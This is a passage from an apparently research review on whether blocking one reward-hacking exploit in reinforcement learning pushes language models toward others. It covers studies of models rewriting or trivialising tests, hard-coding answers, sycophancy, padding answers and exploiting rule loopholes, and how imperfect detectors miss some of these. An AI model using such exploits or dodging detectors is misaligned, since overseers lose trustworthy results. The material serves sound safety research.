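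Li and colleagues describe the wider gaps as increased reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves that in a simple linear model the gap can widen while reliance stays the same. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from three sources, with a weight of 2 for the car, 3 for the background and 3 for the object, and a positive total gives the right answer. If only the object misleads, the total is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. Removing the background from the calculation lowers the total to 2 − 3 = −1. The answer becomes wrong because the background no longer offsets the object, whose weight is still 3. If the background and object both mislead, removing the background raises the total from −4 to −1.

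The UrbanCars accuracies don't distinguish this explanation from a real increase in reliance, since either would produce more errors when the remaining cue misleads. Alavi proves that in the linear model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of images, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. Tests on deep networks mostly agreed. In pictures of birds with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark, removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark misled, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. The losses can be much larger with more shortcuts. When Alavi added eight to pictures of cats and dogs and removed four, accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the remaining ones misled.

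The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that tests for known shortcuts show whether a model avoids them but not what it uses instead. A test for one known reward exploit has the same limitation.

### How classifiers and policies differ

Adversarial training can change which features a classifier uses, as in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial problem, but it doesn't reward the classifier for failing under L1 attacks or in fog. The weakness is a side effect, and it does no harm until an attacker or the weather changes the input in a way that triggers it.

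A policy in reinforcement learning finds exploits through its own trials, without needing an outside attacker. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as exceptionally prone to finding behaviours that earn reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cabinets or under tables. If its designers penalise only the use of the wrong cabinets, hiding things under tables still earns reward, and training reinforces it whenever the robot tries it.

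Unlike perturbation families, exploits also compete for a share of attempts. If each attempt uses exactly one behaviour, the shares add up to 100%, so removing A must increase the share of at least one other behaviour. A classifier's accuracies on fog and noise have no fixed total, so both can improve, as Yin and colleagues found with AutoAugment. Some increase in B is therefore less surprising than negative transfer between two perturbation families, which requires a conflict in how the classifier handles them.

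UrbanCars has features of both. Training favours the second shortcut because it predicts the label, much as a reward favours exploit B. But the classifier learns from a fixed set of images and doesn't search for new shortcuts by trial and error.

These links have different kinds of support. Yudkowsky argues directly that an optimiser will replace a forbidden strategy with a similar one. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that incentives for one task can draw effort away from another, and later papers apply this to AI. Li et al. and Alavi measured what happens when training removes one of several shortcuts. Extending the results on adversarially trained classifiers to exploit displacement is only an analogy, because the theorems and experiments on perturbations do not involve a policy searching for reward.

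### What to expect in experiments

If displacement works as in the KL example, it should be largest when the policy relied heavily on A and honest work rarely succeeds. On impossible tasks, where honest work earns nothing, the policy in the example uses B in 40% of attempts with both exploits open and in 99.8% after A is closed. Cutting the rewards for both exploits to zero would only return the policy to its starting 5% exploitation rate, because no behaviour would earn more than another. Eliminating exploitation would require a negative reward or tasks that the policy can solve.

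Exploration matters because training cannot reinforce an exploit that the policy never tries. Suppose the starting policy uses B once in a million attempts. At that rate, a training run of 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of including it. An experiment could therefore find no displacement because it was too short, and a longer run or a more capable model might give a different result. The result also depends on the strength of the KL penalty, β. With A closed and β at 0.1, the optimal policy would use this rare exploit in only about 0.02% of attempts. With β at 0.03, it would use it in about 95%.

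Closing every exploit leaves the policy with none to switch to, and in the example honest work rises above 99.9%. But it is hard to know that the list of exploits is complete. If the penalties covered B and almost all of A but missed a variant of A that makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's attempts, that variant would grow to about 14%. Under the formula, a replacement only has to earn a high reward and be something the policy already does occasionally. It doesn't have to resemble A, although Yudkowsky's argument suggests it will.

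The conjecture could also fail because of what the network learns from the penalty. A policy penalised for rewriting tests might learn to leave the test file alone, which could reduce hard-coding too. Or it might learn only to avoid the exact edits that the penalty detects. The KL formula cannot predict which of these a network will learn, so experiments that penalise one exploit or close loopholes one after another have to measure B directly and compare it with B for a policy that had the same training without the fix.

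## Experiments that penalise one reward exploit

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, gave a language model a task with three reward exploits and penalised only one of them. The penalised exploit disappeared, but another rose from 1.6% of attempts before reinforcement learning to about 26%. Other studies found that measures against one kind of exploitation reduced other kinds too. None of those studies left a second exploit fully rewarded during training, which may explain much of the disagreement.

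### Three exploits and one penalty

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task based on an arithmetic game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, given 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, the answer is the sum of all three. The model receives two short Python files, one containing the puzzle with a blank for the answer and the other containing a test that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both, and earns full reward if its answer passes its own version of the test.

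Ward and colleagues distinguish three exploits:

- Trivial test: the model replaces the test with one that always passes.
- Constraint removal: the model deletes the rule about using each number once, then solves the easier puzzle.
- Problem substitution: the model changes the puzzle itself and solves an easier one.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on worked solutions, a few of which contained exploits, so that it would later try exploits more consistently. The detector flagged every trivial test and nothing else, and only flagged attempts were penalised.

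| Exploit | Before reinforcement learning | After, no penalty | After, trivial tests penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial test | 2.0% | Most attempts | 0% |
| Constraint removal | 1.6% | Not reported | About 26% |
| Problem substitution | 0.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

The outcome was similar for every penalty size Ward and colleagues tried. Establishing exploit displacement would require comparing constraint removal in the last two columns, but they give no figure for it in the runs without a penalty. Reward training might have taught the model to remove the constraint even without the penalty.

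The indirect evidence favours displacement. Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with gradient routing, a method that leaves the reward unchanged. The model used trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts, but the other exploits did not emerge. The comparison is imperfect because these runs had a lower learning rate and included some extra coding problems. Khalifa and colleagues trained a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without a penalty. It ended up exploiting the task in 96.3% of attempts, almost always by making the test accept any answer.

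Ward and colleagues also suggest why a common exploit may keep another one rare. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces attempts that score above it. Suppose honest attempts earn 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If no attempt exploits the task, the average is 0.5, so an attempt that earns 1 by removing the constraint scores 0.5 above average. If 80% of attempts earn 1 by using a trivial test, the average is 0.9, and the same attempt scores only 0.1 above it. GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, so these advantages become 1 and about 0.33. Penalising trivial tests would restore the larger advantage.

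Even if the penalty displaced some exploitation, it reduced the total, as in the KL example. Without a penalty, trivial tests alone accounted for most attempts. But a developer whose detector finds only trivial tests would not see the remaining exploitation. Judged by the scores available to that developer, the best run without gradient routing was a penalised one in which the model used exploits in 28% of attempts.

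### The same models on other coding problems

Ward and colleagues then tested the trained models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, in the same two-file format. They report each kind of exploit with and without the penalty. The models in the table had no reward training on either set.

| Share of attempts | HumanEval, no penalty | HumanEval, penalty | LeetCode, no penalty | LeetCode, penalty |
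|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial tests | 26.3% | 0.5% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| Hard-coded answers | 2.7% | 3.0% | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| Replaced tests | 0.0% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| Deleted tests | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Other changes to tests | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| All except trivial tests | 2.9% | 6.9% | 43.7% | 38.9% |

The effect on trivial tests carried over almost completely. The other exploits together rose by 4 points on HumanEval and fell by 5 on LeetCode. Neither change is clear evidence of a trend, because there were only three runs of each kind and they varied widely. For example, the rate of hard-coding on LeetCode with the penalty had a standard error of about 10 points. Deleting tests, the closest counterpart to removing the constraint in the puzzles, rose slightly on one set and fell slightly on the other.

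On LeetCode, other exploits seem to have persisted under the penalty rather than increased because of it. Exploits other than trivial tests rose from 11.5% of attempts before reinforcement learning to about 40% afterwards, with or without the penalty. So if the penalty did displace exploitation in the puzzles, this was probably because removing constraints still earned reward there, rather than because of a general shift towards other exploits.

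### Three filler words out of four

Ward and colleagues also built six toy tasks for SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model. In one, the model answers simple questions about household objects and earns 1 point for a correct answer. On questions about colour, it earns a further 0.1 for each different filler word it uses from a list of four ("indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite"), up to 0.3. "A banana is yellow" scores 1.0, and "A banana is actually yellow" scores 1.1. The detector recognised every word on the list except "indeed".

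Without a penalty, the model learned to use both "indeed" and "actually" frequently. With a penalty on the three words the detector recognised, it used "indeed" consistently.

This task does have a comparison without a penalty, although it is described only in words, and it suggests that the displacement was modest. "Indeed" was already frequent without the penalty. It was also the model's preferred filler word from the start. Before training, about 8% of answers contained a word from the list, and in 6.4% the only such word was "indeed". The penalty seems to have turned frequent use into constant use, but much of the remaining exploitation would have occurred anyway. Filler words also don't compete with each other the way the puzzle exploits do, because one answer can contain several.

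Across the six tasks, models trained without a penalty learned both the exploits that the detector recognised and those it missed. Penalised models used almost only the exploits that the detector missed. Discarding flagged attempts from training, instead of penalising them, had the same result.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and detectors for which penalties fail. They tuned the toy tasks so that ordinary training would lead to a high rate of the detected exploit and a penalty would fail to suppress the undetected one. Their results are good evidence that a penalty on one exploit can leave a model using another, but they say they did not measure how often this happens in practice.

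### Gradient routing

Gradient routing uses the same incomplete detector but never changes the reward for an attempt. Ward and colleagues freeze the original model and add two small groups of new neurons to every layer, one permanent and one disposable. Both groups are active while the model attempts the task. Training updates only the disposable neurons if the detector flags the attempt, and both groups otherwise. After training, the researchers delete the disposable neurons, which should remove most of what the model has learned about exploits. A small part of the training runs without the disposable neurons, on coding problems that allow no exploits, so that the model still works after they are deleted.

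On the puzzles, the finished model used exploits of any kind in 1.6% of attempts, down from 4.7% before reinforcement learning, even though the detector still recognised only trivial tests. In a version of the task that allows no exploits, its solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, about as good as the best of the other methods.

Ward and colleagues offer three possible reasons why detecting some exploits was enough to suppress the others:

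- Trivial tests keep earning full reward during training, so the model has little reason to take up other exploits and rarely tries them.
- The disposable neurons may already make undetected exploits likely. Training on such an exploit then changes the model very little, including its permanent neurons.
- The disposable neurons may contain features that many exploits share. Training on an undetected exploit may then strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the permanent neurons.

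The lack of other exploits during the puzzle training is consistent with trivial tests crowding them out. Crowding out cannot explain the results on some of the toy tasks, where the model used undetected exploits throughout training and still lost them after the deletion. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for the other two mechanisms as limited.

A test on LeetCode suggests that the disposable neurons learn something broader than the detected exploit. Before the deletion, the model trained on puzzles used exploits in 39.6% of attempts on LeetCode, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. Most of these exploits were hard-coded answers, which the puzzle task does not allow. After the deletion, the rate fell to 9.9%. But in four of five other versions of the prompts, which looked less like the training task, the trained model used exploits about as often as the starting model, even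 before the deletion.

Suppressing the exploits that the detector catches does not always suppress those it misses. In a toy addition task with the same four filler words, Ward and colleagues swapped the words that the detector recognised with those it missed, and the model trained with gradient routing then used exploits about 60% of the time. Gradient routing also often left models worse at the intended task than a penalty did, perhaps because the researchers deleted neurons that held some useful skills.

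In a larger experiment without reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained exploits, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then gave the trained model 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to look for exploits. It used none, while the untrained model used exploits on about 30% of the tasks. The labels were missing at random, so the training data included labelled examples of every common kind of exploit. This made the experiment easier than the puzzle task, where the detector missed two kinds entirely. The result is also from a single training run.

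### A penalty on every exploit

Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties in the same arithmetic game, but their penalty covered every exploit that the task allows. An attempt earned

1 if the test passed and the answer was right

1 − p if the test passed and the answer was wrong

0 if the test failed

with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, an exploit earned 0.25, more than a failed attempt. Yet every penalty brought exploitation by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The share of puzzles that the model solved honestly kept rising during training.

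Penalising one kind of exploit also reduced another when Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval and LeetCode problems without further training. In the earlier puzzle task, the model trained without a penalty had learned to rewrite the test. On the new problems, the researchers counted solutions that copied expected answers from the visible tests or returned a constant. On HumanEval, these exploits made up 0.38 of the solutions that passed the visible tests without a penalty and 0.15 with the largest one. On LeetCode, the shares were 0.14 and 0.03.

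The comparison has the right baseline, because both sets of figures come from models with the same reward training, with and without the penalty. However, the model had no chance to learn a replacement exploit. The penalty covered every exploit in the training task, and hard-coding on the new problems brought no reward because the model was no longer training. The suppression was also incomplete, since the model's rate on HumanEval before any of this training was 0.03, a fifth of the rate that remained after the penalty.

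Ward and colleagues' results on LeetCode suggest that it matters how many of the exploits a penalty covers. Their penalty on one of three exploits left hard-coding almost unchanged (31.2% without it and 28.8% with it). A model that still earns reward from some exploits keeps using them, and this may be enough to keep it exploiting rewards on other tasks. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models and counted exploits differently. Khalifa and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-nano, to identify exploits, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

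Removing exploits from the worked solutions was even more effective than a penalty. Only about 1.2% of the solutions contained an exploit, but after Khalifa and colleagues removed these exploits, exploitation stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and honest performance was the best of any method they tested. This fits the earlier point that training can reinforce only the exploits a model tries.

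### Suppression across domains

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies three kinds of exploit: sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), length bias (padding answers) and code gaming (such as hard-coding the expected outputs). All three can raise the score from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to rate answers.

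Their method trains a separate classifier, the auditor, on the reward model's internal activations. The auditor estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine, and the policy then trains on

adjusted reward = R × A^γ

where R is the original reward and γ sets the severity. With γ = 2, an answer that the auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one that it considers 20% likely keeps 4%.

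To test whether the protection carried over, they trained auditors on one domain each and measured exploitation in all three.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length bias | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

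Every auditor reduced exploitation in every domain, rather than shifting it from one domain to another. This is probably because each auditor partly detected the other exploits and reduced their rewards too. Beigi and colleagues measured this detection with the AUC, the probability that an auditor scores a random genuine answer higher than a random exploit. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and length bias, where the protection carried over well, but only 0.55 to 0.62 between code gaming and the other two domains, where it was weaker. For instance, the auditor trained on sycophancy roughly halved the length of answers but lowered code gaming by only 13 points.

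Training a policy to seek out one kind of exploit also increased another kind. When Beigi and colleagues trained a policy to seek out exploits in code gaming alone, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. When they trained another policy on sycophancy alone, its code gaming rate rose from 4.2% to 28.3%. The two exploits resemble tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory where doing one makes the other easier.

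### A task with one loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, compared penalties with other measures on Qwen3-4B in two tasks. One was a coding task in which the model could overwrite the tests that evaluated it, and the other was a medical conversation task that partly rewarded sycophancy. In the coding task, the model used the exploit in 0.09% of attempts before reinforcement learning and in about 79% after training without a penalty. When a perfectly accurate detector decided which attempts to penalise, the rate stayed at about 0%, and the model became at least as good at coding as one trained without the loophole.

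The model sometimes still learned the same exploit when detection was less accurate. When the researchers made the detector wrong 10% of the time, the exploitation rate averaged 15%, because the model learned the exploit in one of the three training runs. In that run, the penalty was too small to make exploiting the task less rewarding than failing at it. A wrong answer in the correct format earned a reward of 0.5. An exploit earned 0.5 if the detector caught it and 3.5 if not, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

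The coding task had only one designed loophole, so it could not show whether the model would switch to another. The closest alternative was to overwrite the evaluation while also solving the problem correctly, which did not count as an exploit. When the researchers discarded exploits from training instead of penalising them, this behaviour kept becoming more common and the real exploit reached 0.9%, even with perfect detection. Penalising exploits largely prevented both increases.

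### Differences between the designs

| Experiment | Exploits available in training | Exploits penalised | Measurement of other exploits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, puzzles | Three kinds | One | With the penalty, but not reported without it | Constraint removal reached about 26% |
| Ward and colleagues, filler words | Four words | Three | With and without the penalty | The fourth word went from frequent to constant |
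| Khalifa and colleagues | Rewriting the test or the puzzle | All | Hard-coding on other problems, with and without the penalty | Hard-coding fell |
| Beigi and colleagues | Sycophancy, length bias and code gaming | Whatever the auditor recognised | With and without the auditor | All three fell |
| Wong and colleagues, coding | One designed loophole | That one | No second loophole to measure | About 0% |

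In these experiments, models increased their use only of exploits that still earned full reward during training. The exploits they used less were penalised, earned a reduced reward or appeared only in tests after training. These results are compatible because a model can generalise from a penalty and use other exploits less on new tasks, but still learn one of them if training continues to reward it.

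The puzzle results also limit how much protection to expect from such generalisation. Under the penalty, Qwen3-8B stopped using trivial tests altogether but still learned to remove the constraint. To distinguish displacement from persistence, researchers would need the rate of constraint removal in matched runs without a penalty. More than three runs would help, because two of Ward and colleagues' three runs without any intervention collapsed and ended up solving far fewer puzzles than the starting model. Penalising each of the three exploits in turn would also show whether the result depends on which one the detector recognises, as it did for gradient routing in the addition task. Even penalising both trivial tests and constraint removal might not end the exploitation, because problem substitution would remain unpenalised.

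## Experiments that close loopholes one after another

A developer who sees a model start using a second exploit can close that one too, and keep going until none seem to be left. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) automated this process. The researchers trained a language model to score well under written rules, added a new rule to close each loophole it used, and kept training. Loopholes were still accumulating after 100 rounds, though many of the later ones were rewordings of earlier ones.

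### Turning each loophole into a rule

Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations, such as US rules on share sales by company insiders, that authorities later amended to close loopholes. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 place those same loopholes in invented worlds.

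The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. In the airline system, for example, a traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 for arriving. Nothing in the instructions asks for loopholes. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes six plans.
2. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, works out which actions each plan involves, simulates the results and scores them. Plans that break an existing patch earn nothing.
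3. Training reinforces the plans with above-average rewards.
4. Gemini-3-flash writes a patch, a rule that closes the loophole, for each successful exploit. The next round's instructions include all the patches so far.

The reward for a plan is

0 if it breaks a patch or is malformed

0.5 + q if it obeys the patches but does not beat the best score so far

1 + q if it obeys the patches and beats the best score so far

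where q runs from 0 to 1 according to the plan's rank among the acceptable plans in that round. Suppose the best score so far is 100 and the ranks are evenly spaced:

| Plan (invented figures) | Score | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 2.00 | +1.25 |
| B | 90 | 1.17 | +0.42 |
| C | 60 | 0.83 | +0.08 |
| D | 30 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| E and F (each breaks a patch) | – | 0 | −0.75 |

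If the first four plans had scored only 12, 9, 6 and 3, plan A's reward would still be 0.83 above average. The rule therefore keeps reinforcing the best plan the patches allow, even if its score is low. This helps the search for loopholes continue after patches have closed the high-scoring ones, whereas training on the raw scores might have let the search fade.

### What the rediscovered loopholes show

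After ten rounds, the model's plans had matched an average of 61.25% of the historical amendments across the 32 systems. Liu and colleagues compared this with other ways of producing the same number of plans. In one, they took 60 plans from the untrained model without patches. In another, they added patches to the instructions each round but did not update the model's weights.

| Historical amendments matched | No patches | Patches |
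|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.75% | 42.81% |
| Training | Not tested | 61.25% |

The study lacks the run that matters most for exploit displacement, one with the same training but no patches. Without it, the study cannot show that closing early loopholes caused the model to use later ones. The untrained model matched fewer amendments with the patches than without them.

Patching also can't explain most of the matches, because they came before the loop had written any patches. The first exploit found in each system matched 44.37% of the amendments on average, nearly three-quarters of the final figure. Later plans added about 17 points. The untrained model without patches gained 20 points, from 33.75% to 53.75%, simply by producing more plans.

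A single plan can match many amendments because it can combine several tricks. One airline plan matched nine of the ten. It recommended hidden-city tickets, where a traveller books a cheaper flight that connects through the real destination and gets off there. It also recommended carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags go on to the final stop, and not linking frequent-flyer accounts to these bookings. The 61.25% figure therefore measures how many known loopholes the plans touch on, not how often the model switches to a new loophole after an old one closes.

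US rules on generic drugs provide the clearest example of a succession. The loop's first patch closed a loophole that had let drug companies repeatedly delay a generic competitor, by 30 months each time, until Congress closed it in 2003. The next patches limited payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress had still not passed in 2026. Liu and colleagues call this order a tendency rather than a guarantee. The model's original training data may also have included accounts of these reforms, so the order could partly reflect memory.

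Results on the other rule systems give mixed evidence about the role of memory. Training on the systems with planted loopholes did no better than the best method without training (51.95% against 52.39%), and in the invented worlds it did worse (52.10% against 60.60%). But a model trained on the historical systems scored more than 15 points higher on both sets than models trained directly on them, so it had learned something that carried over. That comparison uses the best of several saved versions of the model, which probably overstates its performance.

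### A hundred rounds of patches

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems.

| Rule system | Loopholes counted | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Historical amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
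| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The number of loopholes kept rising through all 100 rounds, but the plans became less profitable. In four of the five systems, no plan from the last round passed the checks.

The counts are also higher than the number of different exploits the model found. In both the drug-patent and credit-card systems, many later plans reused an earlier plan's mechanism and changed the wording to satisfy the patches. Liu and colleagues don't count the separate mechanisms, but they attribute the repetition to patches that addressed the visible way of earning points and not the mechanism behind it. For example, a patch against paying a rival to delay its product might still allow a favourable licence that has the same effect.

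A reworded exploit still relies on the original weakness, which was never closed. It fits Yudkowsky's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy, but it is weak evidence that closing one loophole makes a model more likely to use a different one.

### Larger penalties and other defences

Each rule system includes penalties, such as 10 points for removed social-media content and 100 for a suspended account. Liu and colleagues multiplied these penalties by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but the share of amendments matched changed little.

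This is consistent with the experiments in which penalties nearly eliminated an exploit, because those penalties applied to the exploit itself. Here they apply to bad outcomes, and a plan that technically follows the rules may never incur them. The reward also depends heavily on a plan's rank within its group, so once a penalty has pushed a plan to the bottom, a larger penalty has little further effect.

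Other defences did little better in three of the historical systems. Without them, the plans matched 70% of the amendments on average. With a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, the plans matched between 67% and 73%, depending on the penalty's strength. Sampling less varied text had the largest effect, reducing the figure to 57%. The untrained model could already match more than half of the amendments across the historical systems, so keeping a trained model close to it offers limited protection.

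All of these results depend on Gemini-3-flash, which simulates the outcomes, writes the patches and classifies whether a plan matches an amendment. Its classifications agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 examples. It made both false matches and missed matches, and sometimes counted a plan as an exploit for doing what the amendment required. In a separate check, people accepted its reading of the actions in a plan in 89.8% of their judgements.

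The model could also have learned to tailor its plans to the simulator's scoring instead of exploiting the rules. To test this, Liu and colleagues asked the policy model which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, which suggests it had not learned how the simulator scores plans. The researchers still treat their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real-world harm.

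### Correcting the reward instead of adding rules

Successive fixes worked better for Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Instead of writing rules against particular behaviours, they corrected the scores that made those behaviours attractive. Their method starts with a flawed reward function and learns an amount to add or subtract at each step of the task:

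repaired reward = original reward + correction

Each round trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which could be a simple set of rules or a system already in use. People say which behaviour they prefer in each pair. The method then learns a new correction from all the preferences collected so far.

Many different corrections usually fit the same preferences. If the original reward ranks a pair of behaviours correctly, the method is designed to leave both scores unchanged. If it ranks them wrongly, the method favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one. This suits exploits, which usually arise because the reward function scores something too highly.

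An invented example shows how the process can handle displacement. Suppose that the policy always picks the option with the highest reward:

| Option | Original reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 10 | 0 |
| Exploit B | 8 | 1 |
| Honest plan | 6 | 7 |
| Better honest plan | 5 | 9 |
| Reference policy | 4 | 3 |

In the first round, the policy chooses exploit A. People prefer the reference policy, so the correction lowers A's reward below 4. The policy then switches to exploit B. This switch is displacement. People prefer the reference policy again, so the correction lowers B's reward too. In the third round, the policy chooses the honest plan. People prefer this plan to the reference policy, and the reward already ranks it higher, so the process stops before the policy tries the better honest plan. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example in which their method stops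 short of the best policy.

They prove that this kind of stopping point is safe in one sense. If πₜ is the best policy for the repaired reward in round t, and J is a policy's average performance on the true objective, then

if πₜ = πₜ₋₁, then J(πₜ) ≥ J(reference policy)

The proof uses the fact that an unchanged policy has already been compared with the reference policy. The repaired reward must match the results of that comparison. If people had preferred the reference policy's behaviour, the repaired reward would rank it higher too, and the current policy could not be the best one for that reward.

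The guarantee requires strong assumptions:

- The comparisons cover everything that either policy might do.
- People make no mistakes. They judge each behaviour by its regret, meaning how much its choices lose compared with the best possible ones.
- The repaired reward agrees with every preference collected so far.
- Training finds the best policy for the repaired reward.
- The method's preference for small corrections fades away over time.

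The theorem does not guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing, and it puts no limit on the number of new exploits before then. If the reference policy is poor, the final policy may be poor too.

### Results in four simulated tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with known exploits:

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps restrictions high when few people have the disease |
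| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Controlling self-driving cars | Rewards high average speed | Blocks a slip road so that traffic on the highway stays fast |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes as watered when the robot visits a sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

In all four tasks, the repaired rewards produced policies that did better than the reference policy on the true objective. After the first round of preferences, no competing method beat the repair method in any task, though in the traffic task a method that learned a reward from scratch matched the repair method early on. Each result is an average of three training runs.

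Performance on the true objective is a useful measure because it falls if a harmful new exploit replaces the old one. Counting only visits to the sprinkler would miss such a change. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not track individual exploits, so their results do not show how often the policy switched to another exploit along the way.

The guarantee also doesn't fully cover the experiments. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, and training did not necessarily find the best policy. Each round needed between 361 and 6,241 comparisons, which real users would have to make themselves.

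The design of the correction made a large difference. When the researchers removed the two terms that keep corrections small in the tomato task, the method raised the reward for the reference policy's route, which passed only a few tomatoes, and the new policy stopped exploring the rest of the grid. Learning a reward from scratch led to another exploit. After 1,800 preferences, the learned reward gave points for every visit to a tomato, even though only the first visit waters it, so the robot stayed at a single tomato.

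A repaired reward can also contain exploits that appear only with more training. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained policies for longer on the final rewards, performance held steady or improved in the pandemic and traffic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

### Hardening the environment

Developers can also close loopholes in the environment without changing the reward or the model. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested this with 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models had access to a command line and files, and carried out tasks such as searching logs, training a small classifier and speeding up a program. Thaman then added four protections, first separately and then together.

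| Protection | Attempts with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that later steps must use | 5.2% |
| Checks that the model carried out each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Protected grading files and strict checks on output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The models completed about as many tasks correctly with all four protections (82.8%) as without them (83.2%). In one log-searching task, OpenAI's o3 had copied the answers from a file meant for the grader. When it could no longer access that file, it solved the task honestly.

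Thaman sorts exploits into six categories but does not report rates for each category before and after hardening, so readers can't be certain whether any category rose. After hardening, all exploits together made up 0.8% of attempts, so no single category can exceed that. Over all the models and tasks, skipping or faking required steps made up 31% of exploits, using leaked information 24%, and tampering with the evaluation 19%. If those shares applied before hardening, the three categories would have made up about 2.0%, 1.6% and 1.2% of attempts, so all three must have fallen. The other three would have made up about 1.7% together, and a rare one could have risen.

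The results for each protection alone also show little sign of widespread switching. Each protection reduced exploitation by between 20% and 42%, but would have had little effect if models simply moved to another exploit whenever one was blocked. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 5.7 points from all four protections together, so the protections seem to overlap. These totals don't rule out some switching.

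This experiment tests a narrower form of displacement than the training experiments do, because the models' weights stayed fixed. A model could look for another exploit during an attempt but could not learn from one attempt to the next. Training in the hardened environment might reinforce whatever exploits remained.

The results also depend on automatic rules that detect exploits from logs of commands and file changes. A manual check of 50 unflagged attempts found no missed exploits, but Thaman warns that the rules may miss new strategies from future models. He expects diminishing returns from hardening unless evaluations keep changing as models improve.
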